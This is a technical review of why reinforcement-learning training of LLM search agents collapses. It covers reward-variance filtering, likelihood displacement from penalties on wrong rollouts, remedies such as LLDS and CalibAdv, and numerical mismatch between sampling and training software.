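Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Correlations as small as those for entropy mainly show that it is uninformative, although the team concludes that it points in the wrong direction. The +0.39 correlation is also only moderate, and some of it may come from including runs with different amounts of filtering, since filtering raised both mutual information and success.

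The test can show that reasoning depends on the question, but not that the reasoning is good. In individual runs, its results were only loosely related to success. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the test matched 91% of one run's reasoning to the right prompt, but that run reached only 16% success and later collapsed. In another run, it matched 36%, and success reached 45%, the highest in that set of experiments.

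### Why uninformative groups may do harm

*RAGEN-2* argues that groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward harm training. Their advantages are zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update, but the training objective may also include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which still change the model. Neither term depends on whether the reasoning suits the question. Over many such updates, the model could learn to write varied, fluent text that ignores its input.

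The team supports this with a bound on $g_{\text{task}}$, the part of the gradient that comes from the reward:

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid X=x)}.$$

The reward's part of the gradient has an upper bound that shrinks as the rewards for prompt $x$ vary less. The bound applies when the advantage is the reward minus the group's average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so its gradient can exceed the bound. When the team sorted prompts by reward variance and measured the gradients, the reward's part grew with the variance, while the part from the KL and entropy terms stayed the same.

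Four models were trained on Sokoban, each using a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance at every step. The success rate was 21.1% with the highest-variance quarter, 19.5% with the next, and 10.7% and 11.0% with the lowest two. The mutual-information measure fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, from 0.95 to 0.73. This is good evidence that reward variance affects both how well the model learns and how closely its reasoning follows the prompt.

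The evidence that the KL and entropy terms are responsible is weaker. If they were erasing the link between prompt and reasoning, weakening them should help restore it. But when the team varied the strength of each term, entropy changed a lot and mutual information changed little. Random differences in reward could be causing much of the damage instead, since they also dominate the update when the real differences are small.

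### Filtering by reward variance

The proposed remedy is to train only on prompts whose rewards vary enough. At each step, the software ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, it keeps the first three. DAPO's dynamic sampling is a milder version that drops only the prompts with zero variance.

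The table shows success rates without and with the filter. FrozenLake is a game about crossing slippery ice, MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics questions, and Countdown is a puzzle in which the model writes a calculation that reaches a target number.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
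| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |

Filtering improved the average score for every model and algorithm tested, though not every individual score. It also made training steps 26% to 41% faster in a test on Sokoban, because each update used fewer rollouts. The table gives the best score each run reached at any point, so it would not show a later collapse. In a separate set of Sokoban runs, success fell below 1% at some point without filtering and with filtering by entropy or response length, but not with filtering by reward variance.

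The filter works badly when rewards vary because of luck. As the team made the ice in FrozenLake more slippery, the filter's advantage shrank, and it nearly disappeared once at least 80% of moves were random. Search agents can have the same problem, because the filter would tend to keep questions that an agent can't look up but sometimes guesses correctly, like those that Zhao, Ding and colleagues found in their training set.

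## How punishing wrong answers can damage right ones

GRPO makes right rollouts more likely and wrong ones less likely. When a wrong rollout closely resembles a right one, the two updates act on nearly the same text, so the probability of the right rollout may stay the same or even fall, although the training objective rewards it. This failure to rise is called *likelihood displacement*. Researchers first described it in Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In search agents, it is one of the main proposed causes of training collapse.

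### Two rollouts with the same query

Suppose the model tries the fragrance question twice. Both rollouts search for "Curious fragrance singer" and get the article on Britney Spears. One then answers "McComb, Mississippi" and the other "Las Vegas, Nevada", so their advantages are +1 and −1. If the two rollouts are identical up to the end of the query, the updates to that part cancel, and training doesn't reinforce the good query. The penalty helps where the answers differ, because lowering the probability of "Las Vegas" leaves more for "McComb".

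The model usually words its reasoning a little differently each time, so the same query follows two similar contexts and the updates don't cancel exactly. The model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, its *hidden state*. An update made in one context carries over to another in proportion to how similar their hidden states are, and the update is larger if the model gave the token a low probability.

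Suppose the model has only two options for the query's first word, and gives the word it used a probability of 0.9 in the right rollout and 0.5 in the wrong one. The error is what the rollout contains minus what the model predicted, which is (0.1, −0.1) in the right rollout and (0.5, −0.5) in the wrong one. Multiplying the two errors term by term and adding gives 0.1, and a similarity of 0.8 reduces this to 0.08. The table shows how one update changes the word's log-probability in the right rollout, in units of the learning rate and counting only the network's last layer.

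| Word's probability in the wrong rollout | Similarity of contexts | Effect of the reward | Effect of the penalty | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.020 | −0.020 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.020 | −0.016 | +0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.020 | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.020 | −0.080 | −0.060 |

The word becomes less likely only in the last row, where the wrong rollout is both improbable and similar to the right one.

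### Removing the penalties

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this effect on mathematics problems. They sampled eight rollouts per question, applied a single GRPO update, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right rollouts. They then repeated the test with every negative advantage set to zero, which removed the penalties for wrong rollouts. The log-probability of the right rollouts generally rose much more without the penalties, and several times as much on many of the questions where ordinary GRPO had raised it least. Since the two updates differed only in the penalties, this is good evidence that the penalties caused the difference.

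On the worst-affected questions, the wrong rollouts were often nearly right, or gave the right answer in the wrong format. But penalties are still useful. With one of the three models, some questions gained less without them, and removing them for a full training run lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 39.8%. When the team cancelled the penalty only on the tokens that did most to make right rollouts less likely, average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO in five comparisons.

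### How the damage builds up in a search agent

Wenlong Deng also led the December 2025 study that traced how search agents collapse. In it, Deng, Li and colleagues define likelihood displacement for a correct rollout with several turns as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ln\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid h_{t-1})-\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid h_{t-1})\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

Here $y_t$ is what the model wrote in turn $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is all the text before it, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. If $\epsilon$ is zero or negative, the rollout hasn't become more likely.

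Their theorem shows, like the example above, that wrong rollouts do the most damage when they are improbable and their hidden states resemble those of right rollouts. Search agents tend to meet both conditions. Retrieved passages differ from the model's own writing, and the team found that the model's later text became less probable with each additional search. Wrong rollouts also come to resemble right ones, because the model learns to write a good first query before it learns to answer reliably. The team counted a wrong rollout's first search as correct if it returned the same documents as a right rollout's. By about step 110, roughly half of wrong rollouts began with a correct search, and by step 140 about 60% did.

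Two rollouts tried to answer "Who won the NRL grand final in 2015?", a question about Australian rugby league. Their queries and retrieved passages were nearly the same, but one answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", which exact match scores as zero. F1 would have given the shorter answer 0.8, but in a group of only these two, GRPO would still turn scores of 1 and 0.8 into advantages of +1 and −1.

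Deng, Li and colleagues use the term "death spiral" for the last of the three phases, in which the probability of right rollouts falls steeply after about step 120. Less probable text produces larger errors, which produce larger updates, which make the text less probable still. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update made the right rollouts less likely on more than half of the questions tested. The first query lost probability faster than the text of the second turn, as one would expect if penalties for wrong rollouts were also making good openings less likely.

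### Penalizing only falls in probability

The remedy, called LLDS, adds a penalty when a rollout with a positive or zero advantage becomes less likely. For each token, let

$$\Delta_{i,t,k}=\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t,k})-\ln\pi_\theta(y_{i,t,k}),$$

which is positive if the probability of token $k$ in turn $t$ of rollout $i$ has fallen. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{LLDS}}=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_t\mathbb 1\Big[\sum_k\Delta_{i,t,k}>0\Big]\sum_k\max(0,\Delta_{i,t,k}),$$

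where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in these rollouts. The indicator $\mathbb 1$ switches the penalty on only if the turn as a whole has become less likely. Suppose a query has three tokens, and their log-probabilities change by −0.30, +0.10 and +0.05. The total has fallen, so the query contributes 0.30. If the changes were −0.30, +0.25 and +0.10, the total would have risen and there would be no penalty. Like the clip, the penalty has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the probabilities haven't changed yet.

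All four Qwen2.5 models that Deng, Li and colleagues trained collapsed within 300 steps with plain GRPO, but none collapsed with the penalty added. One 3B model collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01, but was still stable at step 500 with a weight of 0.2.

Deng, Li and colleagues highlight gains over plain GRPO of 45.2% for the 3B Qwen2.5 base model and 37.1% for the 7B one. The 7B model's average exact match rose from 0.350 to 0.480. The 3B gain comes from a variant that penalizes changes to the final answer less, to encourage more searching. This variant scored 0.440, which is 45.2% above GRPO's score after training on a single dataset (0.303), but only 41% above GRPO's score with the same training data as the variant (0.312). The standard version of the remedy scored 0.360, a gain of 15.4% over the 0.312 baseline.

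These comparisons may also overstate the remedy's effect, because the team didn't rerun the GRPO training and instead used the best scores before collapse from the original Search-R1 paper. When another team retrained both methods on the same data, the remedy improved the 7B model's average F1 by 11%.

### Good searches in failed rollouts

In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GRPO penalizes a good search because the rollout later fails. They counted a search as probably correct if every document it returned also appeared in a successful rollout for the same question. On Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of penalized intermediate steps were probably correct. The share was higher for early searches, which leave more chances for something to go wrong afterwards.

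The estimate depends on how accurately the rule identifies useful steps. A judge model considered 83% of a sample of the steps it counted to be helpful, and human reviewers considered 89% of another sample helpful, so the rule counts some steps that were not useful. It also misses good searches that found different documents, since the judge considered 17% of the steps that had no documents in common with a successful rollout to be helpful.

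Wu and colleagues also found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. They suspect that this gradually ruins the model's language. Penalties push the model away from fluent text that ended in a wrong answer, and there are too few rewards to hold it near other fluent text. In their runs, the output first turned into a mixture of letters and symbols, then into endless repetition of one word.

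### How penalties can dominate when advantages sum to zero

GRPO's advantages for a question always sum to zero, so the negative ones don't outweigh the positive ones just because failures outnumber successes. *HPO* (2026) calculates that with groups of five and a 20% success rate, about 47% of rollouts get a negative advantage and 20% a positive one. But in a group with one success, that success gets +2 and each of the four failures gets −0.5, so the positive and negative totals are equal in size. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that giving every rollout +1 or −1 instead would break this balance.

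The positive and negative advantages in a group balance when each rollout counts once, but many implementations average over all the tokens in the group, so longer rollouts count for more. Suppose the successful rollout has an advantage of +2 and the failures' advantages sum to −2. If the success has 200 tokens and each failure has 300, the totals are +400 and −600. The advantages also need not balance at any one turn. Rollouts that reach a fourth search are probably going badly, so most advantages at that turn may be negative.

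Improbable tokens also have larger effects. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, studied models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over several turns. They show that the size of a token's gradient, measured at the model's output scores, is proportional to

$$\rho\,|A|\,\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_jP(j)^2},$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of the token the model wrote, the sum covers all possible tokens, $\rho$ is the importance ratio and $A$ is the advantage. If the model gives one word a probability of 99% and another 1%, the square root is about 0.014 for the likely word and 1.4 for the unlikely one. A failed rollout full of improbable text can therefore outweigh a fluent successful one with the same advantage.

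The clip makes this worse because it sets no upper limit on the importance ratio when the advantage is negative. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.001 when the model wrote it, and an earlier update from the same batch has since raised that to 0.01. The ratio is now 10. In a successful rollout, the clip would remove this token from the update. In a failed rollout, the formula uses the unclipped term, so the penalty is ten times as strong.

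### Rescaling the advantages

CalibAdv, the method from Wu and colleagues, reduces the penalty on searches that were probably good. The documents found by successful rollouts for a question form a set $\mathcal D^{\text{silver}}$. If a search $s$ returns the documents $\mathcal D_s$, its score and new advantage are

$$c_s=\frac{|\mathcal D_s\cap\mathcal D^{\text{silver}}|}{|\mathcal D_s|},\qquad \tilde A_s=\begin{cases}A_s(1-c_s)&\text{if }A_s<0,\\A_s&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

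Suppose a failed rollout has an advantage of −1. If its first search found only documents that a successful rollout also found, the penalty on that search disappears. If its second search found one such document out of three, that search's advantage becomes −0.67. Searches that largely repeat an earlier one keep the full penalty, so the agent can't avoid penalties by repeating a good query.

For the turn that gives the final answer, CalibAdv instead increases or decreases the positive advantages until they balance the negative ones:

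$$r_g=\frac{|A_g^-|}{A_g^+},\qquad \tilde A_g^+=r_gA_g^+.$$

Here $A_g^+$ and $A_g^-$ are the positive and negative advantages at that turn in group $g$. The ratio $r_g$ would always be 1 if every rollout answered and counted once, but it can be larger when the totals are taken over tokens. For example, if the positive total is 80 and the negative total is −120, the method multiplies the positive advantages by 1.5.

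Finally, CalibAdv puts the marker that opens the model's reasoning into the prompt, so that training no longer changes its probability. Right and wrong rollouts all begin with this marker, so it receives many conflicting updates. Its two main pieces were each clipped over 5,400 times, compared with 102 times for the next most frequently clipped token.

### Which runs collapsed

Wu and colleagues compared several methods using the same training data and search engine. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward neared its peak and then stayed below 80% of that peak for five steps in a row, so a run could count as collapsed without its reward falling to near zero. The table lists each method's average F1 on seven test sets and the step at which it collapsed.

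| Model (training steps) | Search-R1 | SimpleTIR | LLDS | CalibAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (205) | 49.2, step 58 | 49.6, step 65 | 54.7, none | 56.7, none |
| Qwen2.5-3B (410) | 49.6, step 292 | 48.9, step 310 | no usable checkpoint | 52.3, none |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (205) | 44.8, step 40 | 46.2, step 54 | 49.5, none | 51.3, none |

The scores for collapsed runs come from the last checkpoint before the collapse, so part of the stable methods' gain may be due to longer training.

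SimpleTIR discards any rollout that includes a *void turn*, which is a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. It raised a 7B model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from 20.8% to 50.5%, but it delayed collapse in search agents by only 7 to 18 steps. One likely reason is that a search agent can write nonsense and still issue a valid query. In the collapses that Deng, Li and colleagues traced, the share of valid searches hardly changed, so a filter for void turns would have missed many of the damaged rollouts. Xue and colleagues, who developed SimpleTIR, had warned that void turns might not be a useful sign in other tasks.

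LLDS gave no usable checkpoint on Qwen2.5-3B. Wu and colleagues think it restricted exploration too much and trapped the model in a poor strategy. This is plausible, because Deng, Li and colleagues had found that the 3B base model stuck to one search per question under the standard version of LLDS, and they developed the variant with a lighter penalty on answers to fix this. But they had also trained 3B models from the same family successfully, so one failed setup doesn't show that LLDS can't work on this model. The failure may depend on other settings, such as the learning rate or the reward.

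### Cause or symptom?

The single-update experiments show that penalizing wrong rollouts can make right ones less likely. Showing that this causes training to collapse is harder. Deng, Li and colleagues' best evidence is that training collapsed later with a weak penalty on falling probabilities and didn't collapse at all with a strong one. But that penalty would also slow many other kinds of damage, including damage from numerical differences between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them. This result therefore shows that preventing these falls can keep a run stable, but not what started the falls.

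A fall in the probability of individual correct rollouts can also be harmless. If a model writes one successful rollout 80% of the time, and later writes ten different successful ones 9% of the time each, its success rate has risen to 90%, even though each rollout is much less likely than the original one was. This could explain some of the early decline, while the reward was still rising, but not the nonsense that followed.

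Wu and colleagues' evidence that dominant negative advantages cause collapse is mostly correlational. Negative advantages dominated almost from the start, even while the agent was improving, so their dominance alone can't explain why a run collapses at step 58. A more direct test on Qwen2.5-3B varied the balance between positive and negative advantages at the chosen turn of each rollout, without the other parts of CalibAdv. An equal balance worked best. When the positive advantages were too small, the model's language deteriorated and training collapsed. Making them too large kept training stable, but the reward levelled off sooner.

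Other experiments had more mixed results. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) gave negative advantages more weight in two runs with identical settings. One collapsed after about step 78 and the other stayed fairly stable, so letting negative advantages dominate seems to raise the risk of collapse without making it certain. Xue and colleagues also cite work on language-model reasoning in which training on negative updates alone improved stability.

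In tests of CalibAdv's separate parts, rebalancing didn't seem necessary to avoid collapse within 205 steps. Moving the reasoning marker into the prompt was enough for Qwen2.5-7B to finish training, and raised its average F1 from 49.2 to 52.6. Also reducing the penalties on good searches raised it to 56.3, and then rebalancing the final turn raised it to 56.7. Rebalancing also cut the share of outputs that were close to gibberish from about 7% to zero, so it might matter more in longer runs.

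Reducing penalties on searches in general also seems to matter more than identifying which searches were good. When Wu and colleagues halved every penalty on intermediate steps, the score was 55.1, only 1.6 points below full CalibAdv.

### Does this explain why PPO is steadier?

Deng, Li and colleagues object that earlier explanations of collapse don't account for PPO's greater stability. They attribute collapse to GRPO giving every token in a rollout the same advantage, which PPO avoids by using a value model. That is at most a partial explanation. Suppose, as before, that an accurate value model predicts a reward of 0.3 at the start of the fragrance question and 0.9 once the agent has found the article on Spears. If the rollout then fails, PPO gives the later turns an advantage of −0.9, but it still gives the good first query −0.3. On average, GRPO penalizes that query about as much before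 it divides by the standard deviation.

Comparisons of PPO and GRPO have had mixed results. The survey by Li, Chen and colleagues reports that studies generally find PPO more stable and GRPO quicker to learn, often with similar final rewards. But in *R-Search* (2025), GRPO both learned faster and reached a higher reward.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE using the same prompt, data and exact-match reward. GRPO often collapsed, while the other two were stable. The team attributes the collapse to GRPO's group-average baseline, which is noisy because rollouts with many steps vary so much. But REINFORCE's stability also fits the idea that penalties for wrong answers cause collapse. The team describes REINFORCE as using the reward directly, with no baseline. If so, a wrong answer has an advantage of zero and is not penalized.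 REINFORCE also had the highest average score, at 0.437 compared with 0.433 for GRPO and 0.422 for PPO.

PPO also collapsed when Xu and colleagues changed the setup. With a prompt that required reasoning before every action, the model began to produce more and more reasoning markers. With F1 as the reward, it failed to answer more and more often, while the accuracy of the answers it did give hardly changed. A missing answer and a wrong one both scored zero, so the reward didn't encourage the agent to try. Subtracting 0.1 for a missing answer and 0.1 for a rollout without a search stopped this and raised average exact match from 0.391 to 0.429. PPO doesn't use group advantages, so GRPO's way of computing them can't be the only cause of collapse in search agents.

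## When the sampling and training software disagree

Training collapse can come from penalties for wrong answers, but also from differences between the sampling and training software, which have nothing to do with rewards. In most setups, one program generates the rollouts and another trains the model on them. Both load the same weights but compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. This *training-inference mismatch* makes the data off-policy even when developers try to train the model only on text generated with its current weights.

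### Two programs, one model

The *sampler*, the program that generates rollouts, has to produce each rollout one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Developers have optimised samplers such as vLLM to generate many rollouts at once. The *trainer* gets the finished text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, but it also has to compute gradients. These jobs differ enough that most teams use separate programs for them.

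Both programs usually store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds after each addition, the result is 1. If it rounds only at the end, the result is 1.0078. Such differences come from *kernels*, the small programs that carry out operations on a graphics chip. A kernel that combines several operations can keep intermediate results in a more precise 32-bit format, while separate kernels round them to BF16 between operations (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026, *Where Rounding Happens Matters*).

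The order of addition also affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example from a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format can't represent 2.5 and rounds it down to 2. The number of rollouts a kernel processes together can change the order, so even a single program can assign different probabilities to the same text at different times.

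Differences can be much larger in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts, which changes everything the model computes afterwards. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw outputs of the two programs. For an ordinary model, the differences were all close to zero. For a mixture-of-experts model, most were small but a few were very large, especially when the programs had used different experts in many layers.

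In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026), an 8B model wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The sampling and training software gave nearly the same probabilities for most of these words, but where the model wrote "that", the training software gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break. In the paper's training runs the average difference was small, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by about 1, which means the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

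### How small errors add up

Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by about 0.01 per token, or 1%, and the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. Many of them cancel, so over 10,000 tokens the typical total is

$$0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=1.$$

The programs then disagree about the probability of the whole rollout by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

Real errors cancel less than independent errors would. The sampler is more likely to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does, so the trainer's probability for the sampled text is lower than the sampler's on average. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports an error of about 0.02 per token with a sampler that stored numbers in only 8 bits. Over 377 tokens, the maximum response length, independent errors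 of that size would typically add up to 0.4. The measured total on long responses was 8.9, which suggests that most of the errors had the same sign.

The policy gradient is an average over rollouts from the policy being trained. If the rollouts come from a slightly different distribution, the average is biased, and using more rollouts doesn't remove the bias.

### Training without any mismatch

Mismatch is hard to identify as the cause of a collapse in an ordinary run, because bad settings or a bad reward can produce similar curves. In May 2026, Zhong and colleagues removed the mismatch by building VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. It uses the trainer's model code, and its kernels add numbers in the same order however many rollouts they process.

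The first experiment used REINFORCE because it has no clipping that could hide the effect. The model was a mixture-of-experts with 30 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with either vLLM or VeXact as the sampler.

| Sampler | Training reward | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, around step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after its decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

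The vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then declined, while the VeXact run kept improving. A 1.7B model without mixture-of-experts layers was also much less stable with vLLM than with VeXact.

The VeXact comparison is better evidence of a cause than the experiments on penalties for wrong answers, because VeXact removes one suspected cause, the mismatch, and leaves the training objective unchanged. The 30B comparison has only one run per condition, but Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern with GRPO on a 1.7B model with three random seeds, on a second set of problems, and with a Llama model. These results show that mismatch alone can make a run collapse, but not that it explains every collapse.

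### Which old probability to use

GRPO's importance ratio compares a token's current probability with its old one. Because sampling and training run in separate programs, the old probability can come from either. The trainer can *recompute* it from the old weights or *reuse* the value the sampler recorded. Both methods failed when Zhong and colleagues tried them on the 1.7B model.

With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. With reused probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

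Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer, with the same weights, gives it 0.08. If the trainer recomputes the old probability, the importance ratio starts at 0.08/0.08, or 1, which hides the mismatch. The token still appears in 10% of rollouts, though the trainer's policy would produce it in only 8%, and the update doesn't correct for the difference. Zhong and colleagues found that recomputing distorted the update differently for positive and negative advantages, and more for negative ones. The usual measure of how far the policy has moved compared the trainer with itself, so it stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was falling.

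If the trainer reuses the sampler's probability, the ratio is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8, before any learning. This accounts for how often the token was sampled, but the gradient is still computed from the trainer's version of the model, so an update that raises a token's probability in the trainer may not raise it in the sampler. To test this, Zhong and colleagues checked tokens after early updates and found that the probabilities of 17.3% had moved in the opposite direction from their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising, because likelihood displacement can move probabilities the wrong way even without a mismatch. The 17.3% is therefore better evidence that there was a problem than of how large it was.

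### Reweighting the tokens

A standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's update by the trainer's old probability divided by the sampler's. The token in the example gets a weight of 0.8, which offsets its being sampled too often. If GRPO's own ratio also uses the old probability recomputed by the trainer, the clip responds only to changes from training, and the weight corrects the mismatch separately.

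The weights can be very large. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the sampler and 0.05 in the trainer gets a weight of 50, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues calculated that the upper bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as high with exact weights as with none. *Truncated importance sampling* therefore caps the weight, often at 2, which reduces noise but leaves some bias on the capped tokens. Weighting each token separately also doesn't correct for how likely the sampler was to write the text before that token.

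Zhong and colleagues found in their tests that truncated importance sampling closely tracked the VeXact run when combined with a rule that discarded rollouts with a large total mismatch. They caution that the thresholds for such methods are mostly guesswork without a mismatch-free run to compare against.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues improve on the fixed cap by making it depend on each token's probability. The same difference in a model's raw outputs changes the ratio a lot for an unlikely token and very little for a near-certain one, so a fixed cap mostly affects unlikely tokens. Their cap is $1+2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the trainer gives the token, apart from a small adjustment for tokens that are almost certain. The cap is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.23 for one with 90%.

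### Why a small bias compounds

Fine-tuning on another model's text is usually stable, even though the two models' probabilities differ far more than the sampler's and trainer's do. So the size of the mismatch alone can't explain the instability. Marek and Ryabinin argue that training becomes unstable because the sampler changes along with the trainer.

Suppose every rollout earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn, and the next word is either "birthplace" or "hometown". The trainer gives "birthplace" a probability of 0.6. Each time "birthplace" appears, the update raises its raw score by 0.4 units, and each time "hometown" appears, the update lowers the score for "birthplace" by 0.6 units. If "birthplace" appears 60% of the time, the average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. But if the sampler produces it 70% of the time, the average change is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.10, and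 training pushes the trainer's probability toward the sampler's.

If the sampler stayed fixed, this would stop once the trainer reached 70%. But the sampler then receives the trainer's new weights and adds the same error to them, so its value is again higher than the trainer's, and the push continues for as long as training does.

Marek and Ryabinin call this push *drift*. If $s$ is the gradient of a token's log-probability, $R$ is the reward and $q$ is the sampler's distribution, the average update after a given piece of text is

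$$\mathbb E_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[R]\;\mathbb E_q[s]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

Only the second term depends on which tokens led to which rewards. GRPO's group average shrinks the drift but doesn't remove it, because advantages sum to zero across the responses to a question, but not at each point in the text. For example, once the agent has found the article on Britney Spears, its expected advantage is positive, so the drift pulls the trainer toward the sampler. After a mistake, the expected advantage is negative and the drift pushes the trainer away.

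*Score centering* subtracts the average gradient $\mathbb E_q[s]$ from each token's gradient. In the example, this turns +0.4 and −0.6 into +0.3 and −0.7, so the average is zero again. The method has no weights that can explode, but it needs the sampler's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Storing them for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes, so Marek and Ryabinin store only the top 128 and estimate the rest from the trainer.

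They tested the method on a 30B mixture-of-experts model with samplers of decreasing precision. With 8-bit numbers, uncorrected training was stable for 800 steps and reached 58% training accuracy. When the sampler also stored its memory of earlier text in 4-bit floating-point numbers, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. With cruder integer formats, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12% and every other method less than 5%.

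Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made these conditions severe. They expect a milder mismatch to do the same damage over a longer run, which fits the idea of drift, but they lacked the resources to test it. The severity of the rounding also doesn't predict collapse well across studies. Marek and Ryabinin's uncorrected 8-bit run was stable for 800 steps, while Zhong and colleagues' model of the same size declined after 280 steps with a milder mismatch. One possible reason is that Zhong and colleagues allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, while Marek and Ryabinin used short ones.

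### Is it a problem of precision?

In October 2025, Qi, Liu and colleagues argued in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the mismatch is fundamentally a problem of numerical precision, and that developers could nearly eliminate it by changing one setting, the number format, from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16, the older one, uses more of them for precision and fewer for range.

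| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for range | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for precision | 7 | 10 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | about 3 × 10³⁸ | about 66,000 |

BF16 became standard because its range prevents numbers from overflowing or vanishing during pretraining. Qi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning starts from a model whose numbers have already settled into a moderate range, so precision matters more than range. In their measurements, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. FP16 still needs *loss scaling*, which multiplies gradients so that small ones don't round to zero, then divides them again before the update. Standard training libraries already include it.

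One comparison used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5B model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model can already solve all of them, a sound training method should reach nearly 100%. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. Adding truncated importance sampling raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but only delayed the collapse. A version that weighted or discarded whole responses was stable but slow, and reached 95%. With FP16, a basic policy gradient reached 99%, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. FP16 also helped in larger tests, including ones with a 14B model and a 30B mixture-of-experts model.

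Corrections to the gradient still optimise the trainer's version of the model, although users get the sampler's version. FP16 avoids this problem by making the two versions nearly identical. Qi and colleagues don't claim that FP16 is always best, and note that very large models might overflow its range.

One of the paper's results complicates its claim that BF16 is the root cause. Training in BF16 was fully stable when the sampler used 32-bit numbers, although this made sampling nearly three times slower. Coarse rounding in the trainer was therefore not enough to cause a collapse.

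Ke, Cai and Wang took this further in October 2026 by varying how PyTorch, the library behind most of this software, runs the model. PyTorch can run a model directly or first compile it into combined kernels. They tested all four combinations of these modes in the sampler and trainer, using BF16 throughout. Training was stable when both programs used the same mode and collapsed when they used different ones. When the trainer ran the model directly, switching the sampler from compiled to direct execution restored stability without extra precision in training.

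They then looked for the places where compilation changes the rounding, and found one in the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text. Keeping its intermediate results at 32 bits in the trainer, as the compiled sampler did, prevented collapse in all four models they tested and added only 1% to 2% to the trainer's computing time. Yet it reduced the average mismatch by only 3% to 22% in the three models they measured. When they raised only the precision of another calculation, the mismatch increased slightly in two of those three.

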